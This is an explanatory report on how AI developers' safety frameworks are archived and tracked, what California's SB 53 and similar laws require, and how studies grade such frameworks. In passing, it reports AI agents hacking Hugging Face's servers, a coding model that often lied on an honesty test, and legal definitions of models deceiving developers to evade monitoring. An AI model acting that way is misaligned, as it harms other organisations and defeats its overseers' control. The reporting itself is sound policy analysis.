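On 21 July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the compliance framework that OpenAI announced in May. The previous version, dated 18 July, had a hash beginning f7069bac, and the new version's hash began 038297ec. Someone who saw only the hashes might have suspected OpenAI of quietly rewriting its legal commitments.

The actual difference was trivial. Both versions had eight sentences, and the only one that changed contained a "Keep reading" list of links to other OpenAI articles. A post dated 20 July had appeared at the top, two older posts had moved down, and one about OpenAI's "Bio Bug Bounty" had dropped off the end. The list probably updated automatically.

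ConductAtlas's written summary makes a small error in naming a post about teenagers as the one that OpenAI replaced, when that post had only moved down one place. ConductAtlas also uses Anthropic's Claude models to help rate how serious each provision is, although Anthropic is one of the companies it tracks. Readers should use its record of the wording and judge for themselves what a change means.

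The full framework is far longer than eight sentences, so ConductAtlas appears to have been tracking the page that announces it rather than the PDF. This is a bigger problem than the false alarm, because a tracker set up this way would record nothing if OpenAI replaced the PDF and left the announcement alone.

The tracker's operator could prevent this kind of false alarm by excluding lists of links in step 3, but the tracker could then miss meaningful changes to those links. On 19 August, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new version of OpenAI's general safety page with three more sentences than the 2 June version. The increase came from three copies of the notice "Your browser does not support the video tag", which are noise. But OpenAI had also replaced the four featured links further down the page, dropping the one to its April 2025 post on the updated Preparedness Framework.

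OpenAI may have been featuring newer posts, and removing a link doesn't withdraw the framework, but newcomers who started at the safety page no longer had a direct link to the rules on when OpenAI would stop developing a model. A filter that excluded lists of links would have hidden this change too.

### What the main projects cover

The nonprofit Internet Archive runs the largest collection, the Wayback Machine. The Wayback Machine has preserved more than a trillion web pages since 1996, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Open Terms Archive's *Collections* lists two collections on generative AI. The Midas Project runs two trackers, Watchtower and the Seoul Tracker, and METR keeps a list of published frameworks. AGORA, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, is an archive of AI laws and policies.

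| Project | What it records | How often | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Web pages and files of all kinds | Varies from page to page | Internet Archive |
| GenAI Governance Archive | 56 documents from 12 AI services | Twice a day since 11 November 2025 | University of Bremen |
| Generative AI Contrib | 141 documents from 48 AI services | Twice a day since September 2023 | Volunteers |
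| Watchtower | Changes to safety policies and breaches of them | As the group finds them | The Midas Project |
| Seoul Tracker | Signatories' progress on the Seoul commitments | As companies publish or change policies | The Midas Project |
| List of published policies | Safety frameworks and their earlier versions | As companies publish them | METR |
| AGORA | Text of AI laws and policies, with summaries | Copies from a particular date | Georgetown University |

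A reader can enter a page's address in the Wayback Machine and choose a date to see a saved copy. According to *AI scraping is unintentionally hurting the Wayback Machine* (2026), journalists use it to check edits to articles, and researchers use it to follow changes in policies. It saves some pages daily and others rarely, so there may be no copy from the week that matters. Anyone can ask it to save a page immediately, and it is sensible to do this before publicly criticising a developer's wording.

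The two generative AI collections at Open Terms Archive have a more regular schedule but a narrower purpose. The Bremen researchers want to help people analyse how AI providers regulate the use of their products, so their collection is probably strongest on terms of service, privacy policies and usage policies. It would be a good place to look for changes in how Anthropic uses personal data, but perhaps not for changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

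Watchtower deals more directly with safety commitments, and it covers broken promises as well as edited ones. Gallagher gives an example from August 2025, when xAI published a framework promising not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Software that compares versions could not have found this, because xAI had not edited the framework, so someone had to read it alongside the new model's test results.

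The Seoul Tracker assesses the sixteen companies that made the original pledge, using five components, according to The Midas Project's *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable*. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, called the grades "one opinionated take" and asked readers not to take them too seriously. The tracker is therefore more useful for checking whether a document exists than for judging its quality.

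METR's list is the easiest way to find old versions of a framework, but it dates each version only by month. Anthropic issued versions 3.1 and 3.2 of its policy in April 2026, so someone who wants to know which was in force on 15 April has to look for exact dates elsewhere.

AGORA's copies are useful for finding a document, but less reliable as proof of its exact wording. AGORA's plain-text version of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework comes with a warning that tables and footnotes may be missing. Some hyphens in that version have become question marks, and "OpenAI" sometimes ends in a lower-case L, so a word search could miss passages.

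An old copy of a page can still be useful as a record of what the page said at the time. AGORA's summary of the Seoul commitments relies on a copy of the UK government's text from 22 September 2024, more than four months before the government added new signatories to the page. That copy omits the companies added later, but it is very useful for establishing who had signed by that September.

### Where the record has gaps

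A website can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away, usually in a file called robots.txt, or it can block them outright. News publishers have increasingly done this to the Internet Archive's crawlers. A January 2026 count found 241 news sites that denied them access. By May, more than 340 local outlets in the United States were limiting the Archive's access, according to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026). The Internet Archive warns that blocking leaves "holes in the public record of the web".

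Gaps in archives of news sites affect the record of what AI developers promised, because companies often make their promises to reporters, as Google and Anthropic did in the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and the White House pledges. If an outlet that blocks archives deletes an article, the promise in it could be hard to recover.

The publishers fear that AI companies will use archived articles as training data, although none had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened. AI companies' demand for text may therefore be making it harder to preserve a record of what those companies promised.

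A tracker can also miss a document if nobody has given it the address. When researchers at the AI Accountability Lab collected the terms of AI services, they found Microsoft's Copilot terms only through a web search, because none of the Microsoft pages they had checked linked to them.

PDFs are harder to track because a developer may give each new version a new file name, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness Framework. A tracker watching only the old address would detect no change. The best solution is to watch both the PDFs and the page that links to them, though this fails if the developer doesn't link to the new version there.

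Trackers can also miss text in expandable menus. According to its *Declarations maintenance*, Open Terms Archive by default downloads a page without running its scripts, the small programs that load extra text in a reader's browser. Users can turn scripts on, and ConductAtlas uses a real browser for pages that need one, but neither is sure to collect text that appears only after a reader clicks a button like OpenAI's "Load more". Such gaps are easy to overlook. A tracker reports an error if a page disappears, but it reports no change if a paragraph is missing from both of the versions it compares.

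A tracker may cover some developers more fully than others. In October 2026, ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* listed 17 documents for OpenAI, eight for Anthropic and only one, marked "Monitoring pending", for Google DeepMind. If it recorded no changes at Google DeepMind, that would not be evidence that the company's policies had stayed the same.

### Who pays for the record

Much of this work depends on a few people. Zach Stein-Perlman alone ran *AI Lab Watch*, a site and newsletter about developers' safety practices. The newsletter covered Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in October 2024 and OpenAI's rewrite of its framework in April 2025. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the project in September 2025, the month of the last issue listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page. Anyone who relied on it would have missed all five versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic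 issued in the first half of 2026.

The Midas Project relies on public donations, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. OpenAI has also sent it a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which Johnston discussed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Answering a subpoena takes time and often requires lawyers, which is a much heavier burden for a small charity than for the company that sends it.

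Open Terms Archive has raised about €4,000 in total through its public donation account, according to its finances page. Partners such as the University of Bremen and the French foreign ministry also host and sponsor some of its collections, so these donations aren't the project's whole budget.

Partners can also leave, but a collection can survive if somebody else takes over. According to Open Terms Archive, a clinic at the Sciences Po law school in Paris started the older generative AI collection for a research project, and volunteers continued it when the project ended. The European Commission has run its own copy of the software since December 2023, so a public body could probably do the same for safety frameworks.

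Starting a tracker need not take much technical work. Ben Swift began one for Australian government agencies' AI statements on his laptop during a launch event in November 2025, according to *About this tracker*, a page from ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University. By June 2026 it covered 112 statements and had recorded 436 changes. But agencies had been publishing the statements since February 2025, so the first nine months are missing. Someone who starts a tracker today can fill such a gap from the Wayback Machine if it saved the right pages. It is probably harder to secure the time of people who know the documents well enough to see which changes matter.

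### What developers could do themselves

Developers could do most of this work for their own documents with little effort. They could give every version a permanent address, list all versions with exact dates on one page, and keep a change log that shows the old and new wording side by side. They could also put the full text on an ordinary web page, so that readers and archiving programs wouldn't need to open a menu or find a PDF.

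The UK government's page for the Seoul commitments already has some of these features. It shows the dates it was first published and last updated, and readers can sign up for emails. But the entry for 7 February 2025 doesn't name the organisations the government added, so a reader still needs an older copy to see which ones were new.

Advance notice would help too. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examined 14 policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from the second half of 2025. Seven came without advance notice, but the researchers chose the examples to show different kinds of notice, so the sample can't show how common this is. In one of the better cases, Facebook gave ten weeks' notice of a change to how it uses people's conversations with AI. If an AI developer gave similar notice before loosening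 a safety rule, critics could object before it released its next model under the new rule.

Even a very good company archive would still be under the company's control. Fortune (2026) points out that newspapers can archive their own articles, but that an outside copy is harder to tamper with and can show what an outlet revised after publication. A developer could address this problem by sending each new version to a library or the Internet Archive on the day of publication and printing the file's hash in the announcement. Anyone could then check the company's copy against the outside copy.

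## What must developers publish by law, and have they done so?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a safety report by the time they release each new model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both posted frameworks written with such laws in mind. A watchdog group accuses OpenAI of leaving out risk ratings that it promised in its framework, and SpaceXAI released a major model six days before publishing the model's card. California's attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties for such breaches, has not announced a case over either.

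### Whom the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework, but smaller ones must still publish a short report on each model.

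The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training reaches 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the stricter European rules but fall outside SB 53. Few models exceed California's threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

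SB 53 uses a computing power threshold to define a frontier model, so developers can't decide for themselves which models count, as OpenAI did when it said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". But outsiders usually can't check whether a model meets the threshold, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether people outside the company could verify who is covered.

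### The framework and the 30-day rule

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, its use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

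The statute sets almost no minimum for what the company must say about each subject. A developer could probably cover the subject of outside assessors by writing that it hires them when it judges them useful. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described the law's requirement as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended this looseness, arguing, in Gallagher's summary, that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

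The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute doesn't define "material".

The 30-day deadline lets a developer apply a changed framework before publishing it. Suppose a developer loosens its rule on bioweapons tests on 1 June, releases a model under the looser rule on 10 June, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 30 June. It has met the deadline, but anyone who checked the release against the published framework in mid-June was using a rule the company had already dropped.

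SB 53 also does not require developers to keep old frameworks online, date each version or mark what changed. A developer could comply by replacing the file at the same address and adding a paragraph of justification. Readers would know that the company had changed something important and why, but they might need someone else's saved copy to see the old wording.

### The report due with each model

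Every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A smaller developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Large developers must add summaries of:

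- their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model.

A system card that contains all this is enough, so companies that already published good cards had little extra to do.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about bias, privacy or the effects of chatbots on children.

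SB 53 defines "deploy" broadly, as making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably not have excused a late model card under this definition, because members of the public were using the model for their own purposes.

### What can stay secret

A developer may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the full text for five years. This is an improvement on the White House pledges, which let companies leave out dangerous findings without saying so.

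Some information never reaches the public. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency, summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the agency within 15 days of discovering them. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the agency must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

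An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That was a serious concession because OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### What counts as "conspicuous"?

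SB 53 has twelve definitions, but "conspicuously" isn't one of them. An earlier California law, the California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, requires commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy conspicuously, and it lists ways to do so. The company can put the policy on its home page or link to it from there. A text link qualifies if, for example, it includes the word "privacy" or stands out from the surrounding text by its size, colour or typeface. A link also qualifies if a reasonable person would notice it.

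This is why so many websites have a small "Privacy" link at the bottom. Readers have learned where to look, and a regulator can check compliance in a minute.

SB 53 has no equivalent, and the older act's definitions apply only to its own chapter of the code, though a judge could still look to them for guidance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would be an interesting test because a reader who knows the title can find the file with a search engine, but someone who knows only that OpenAI must have a framework could easily find the Preparedness Framework instead.

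The legislature could fix this cheaply by requiring a home-page link with a standard label, such as "AI safety framework".

### Penalties, and who can enforce the law

Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. It is unclear whether each day of delay counts as a separate violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

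Gallagher argues that the maximum penalty of $1 million will deter very little. When she wrote in spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, so the maximum penalty was less than half an hour's revenue. The bad publicity from losing such a case would probably hurt much more.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Midas Project can complain about a missing report, but it can't sue the developer under SB 53. The penalty clause also covers only large developers. A smaller developer that never posted its report would be breaking the law without risking this penalty, although the state might be able to sue it under the Unfair Competition Law.

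Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include this requirement.

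*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by Ziosi and twelve co-writers led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a more favourable account. It describes the law as an exchange in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. It presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and leaves open basic questions such as how detailed a framework should be.

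The statute clearly sets out the first half of this exchange but contains much less of the second. State officials receive confidential summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives nobody the power to inspect a developer or test its models. ARI's description seems closer to the text, and the Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One co-writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

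Employees may be the most useful check on compliance. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. But the legislature removed contractors from these protections, though a contractor who tests models may know as much about a breach as an employee.

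### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Mondaq argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act imposes general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to meet them.

| Law or code | What developers must make public | What goes to a public authority | Outside checks | Dates |
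|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | None required | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; transparency reports | Incident reports | No audit required | Enacted December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; transparency reports | Incident reports | Independent audit every year | Signed 6 July 2026 |
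| EU, AI Act | Summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents | No yearly audit | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU, Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full framework and model reports | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |

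Gallagher describes the Code's obligations as similar to those of the American laws. Both require developers to have a framework and follow it, but the Code requires less publication. Its signatories must give the full documents to the EU's AI Office, but they must publish only summaries, and only in some circumstances. The European public therefore learns less than the Californian public, although the European regulator may learn much more than its Californian counterpart.

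Illinois adds the audit requirement that California dropped. Auditors can examine internal records that journalists and watchdogs cannot see. Gallagher warns, however, that an audit is only as good as the rules the auditor checks against. A company whose framework requires little can pass easily.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. The company kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy so it could keep describing what it considers good practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

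Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that the two documents are the wrong way round. She says the compliance framework is much thinner, defining tiers of risk but attaching no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed promises are in the document that Anthropic can break without a penalty. She sees this as Anthropic treating the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

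Anthropic could fairly reply that if every sentence of a policy can cost the company $1 million, its lawyers will remove the ambitious ones, and that having two documents lets it keep publishing goals it might miss.

Separating the voluntary policy from the compliance framework also matters less than it first appears, because SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic could have made the same change even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its compliance framework, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. The separation matters when a company breaks a rule it has left in place, because the attorney general can act on a breach of the compliance framework but perhaps not on a breach of the voluntary policy.

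SB 53 may cover more than the document Anthropic labels as its framework. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description well, so the attorney general could argue that it is also binding. Anthropic would presumably answer that the law requires one framework and that it has said which one it is. The state could more safely rely on the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

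### OpenAI before May, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In the meantime, its website had the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute was over that earlier document. OpenAI said then that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", so it evidently did not think it was missing a framework.

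The Midas Project argued that any model with High cybersecurity capability needed safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, while OpenAI argued that such a model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI stated this condition in the safety report it issued with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

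The evidence favours the critics, at least on whether readers could have known about the condition. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the model that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Steven Adler, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who all read such documents closely, did not find these ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work.

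OpenAI's argument about process is stronger. It publicly explained its interpretation when it released the model, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. A company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to have pointed out the awkward wording in its own report.

OpenAI's duty under the statute depends largely on whether the added condition materially changed the existing rule or only clarified it. If it was a material change, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and a passage in the report on one model would be a poor substitute. If it was a clarification, OpenAI did not have to publish anything more. The good-faith exception would not settle the matter, because it covers reasonable statements that turn out to be misleading, not failures to follow a framework.

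Even so, a court might hesitate to penalise a company for one plausible reading of a badly written rule.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second accusation is easier to check. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

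OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune's reporters found no tiers in any of the system cards, and no sections for the four categories. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead.

OpenAI did not claim that the tiers were there. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

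The gap is more serious in some categories than in others. For cyber offence, it looks like a labelling problem. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, and that threshold is worded almost identically to Tier 3, so a reader can work out the missing tier. Weapons are partly covered, since the Preparedness Framework deals with biological and chemical capabilities.

The Preparedness Framework, however, has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project points out, so readers have no rating from which to infer the tier for that risk. OpenAI did publish some relevant information in the Astra card's section on alignment tests. But without a tier, nobody outside the company can tell which safeguards it had promised to apply. OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated the risk of loss of control at Hugging Face.

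The omission on manipulation is harder to treat as a breach of the reporting rule, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. The category probably comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which has the same four categories. The attorney general would instead have to argue that OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework, which is a separate violation.

If the Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company must follow it and publish summaries of the assessments it requires. In that case, the cards are probably incomplete if OpenAI assigned tiers but did not publish them. If it never assigned tiers, it seems to have broken the framework. OpenAI could argue instead that the document only explains existing practice, but then the Preparedness Framework would have to meet the law's requirements by itself, including the one on models that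 circumvent oversight. Mondaq's description of the document as "a voluntary governance structure" fits that argument, while Fortune treats it as the policy that the law requires.

Based on the published documents, the allegation about loss of control looks well founded, and the one about cyber offence looks technical. OpenAI could answer both by publishing a table of twelve ratings, four for each release.

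### Reports that came after the model

A late report is the simplest breach to prove, because the proof requires only the launch date and the publication date. The clearest case is Grok 4.5, whose card is dated six days after launch. SpaceXAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer, especially as its affiliates' revenues count too. It might have a defence if it had posted the required information elsewhere on its website by launch day. Otherwise, it is difficult to see how a card with that date could count as published "concurrently" with the launch.

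Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think without new safety results six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The update appears to have run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it did, the law probably required Google to publish a report on a new frontier model that day.

Google could reply that the update was not a "substantially modified version". The statute leaves considerable room for this argument, because each developer's framework must explain how the developer decides when a modification is substantial. The argument would be harder to make for a new model.

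### Has any authority acted?

No developer is publicly known to have been penalized or sued in California for failing to publish a safety document. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

When the California Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, he or she said that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The attorney general's suit over the Hugging Face attack claims public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which depends on a developer failing to publish a safety framework or filing a report late. But the attorney general says in the suit that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations",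 as quoted by the Associated Press.

The state said that attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident in which agents break into another company's servers without hurting anyone can easily fall outside both definitions.

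Any report of the incident to the Office of Emergency Services would have been confidential, so the public would still have depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face to learn about it.

The attorney general may have decided that his lawyers' time was better spent on the suit over the attack. That suit could force OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas a case about missing tiers might bring in a few million dollars. The smaller case would still be useful because it would establish what "conspicuously", "material" and "concurrently" mean, which each developer now interprets for itself.

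### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but would not by itself make more information public.

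Governor Gavin Newsom went much further on 18 November 2026. Under the recommendations in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

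State-set standards would address Gallagher's objection that companies write the rules they are judged by, and independent testing would address ARI's objection. California has started on independent testing. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. Gillian Hadfield, who advised on the recommendations, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had earlier proposed a similar arrangement, in which licensed private bodies would work out how to meet goals the government sets.

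These are still recommendations, and federal law could supersede them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws in March 2026 but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress did that, developers could take their frameworks down again, with only their voluntary promises to prevent it.

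## How much do the published documents tell a reader?

The documents show fairly well what a developer has promised, but much less about what it does. In one study the best safety framework earned about a third of the available marks, and in another no company got better than a C+. But a low score can mean that a company takes few precautions, or only that it has not described its precautions where the graders looked.

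### How researchers grade a document

Most of the grading studies follow roughly the same procedure. The researchers choose criteria, search for public evidence on each, and score what they find. Then they weight the criteria and add up the results.

Suppose a researcher grades a company on four equally weighted criteria. The company gets 40 out of 100 for its risk thresholds, 30 for outside testing and 20 for its plans for handling incidents. The researcher can't find any policy on protecting staff who report safety problems, so the company gets 0 for that. Its average is (40 + 30 + 20 + 0) ÷ 4 = 22.5%.

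A reader then finds the staff policy on the company's careers site. The researcher gives it 30, which raises the average from 22.5% to (40 + 30 + 20 + 30) ÷ 4 = 30%. The score has risen by a third, although the company's staff are no better protected than before. The company would also have scored 22.5% if it had no staff policy at all, instead of one that was hard to find.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who graded companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that companies often withdraw documents from their websites or place important ones several layers deep. A company can therefore get a lower safety score because its website is badly organised.

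### What the frameworks commit developers to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria formed four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Phrases like "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

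Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the test is hard. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and accepts that a young field will do badly compared with industries that have decades of practice. Comparing the scores with what developers already do is more useful. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

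Some gaps appear in nearly every framework. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already thought of. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven scored zero on internal audit. A reader of a typical framework can learn which dangers the company watches for, but not how much risk it would accept.

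Which company ranks first also depends on the weights. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. On the other three groups, OpenAI averaged about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. A reader who cares mostly about how a company identifies and analyses risks could reasonably put OpenAI first.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the April 2025 version of the framework obliges OpenAI to do. They compared it with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and classified its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that OpenAI had given low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 categories, and that the framework requests some evaluations but demands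 none.

The most important evidence in the published documents is that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the safeguards recommended by the company's Safety Advisory Group or decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. This power makes many of the apparent rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework closer to defaults that one person can set aside.

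The other findings are weaker. The catalogue includes environmental harm, job quality and unfair discrimination, which OpenAI did not write this framework to address. The framework also provides for research, though not systematic evaluation, in three of the 21 categories. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities, but "permits" would be more accurate, because it only leaves them without extra required safeguards.

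The method partly explains the finding that the framework demands nothing. In this scheme, a demand is something nobody can work around, and Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No company document could pass that test, however strict its wording. A framework is binding only if someone can enforce it, and in California the attorney general is now among those who can.

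### What the wider studies measure

On 7 July 2026, NPR stations carried a report that a third-party review had found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) identifies the review as the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

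Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", in WBUR's words. All four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

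The AI Safety Index's reviewers considered benchmark results, reported incidents, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers as well as published promises, so a company with an excellent safety page can still get a poor grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

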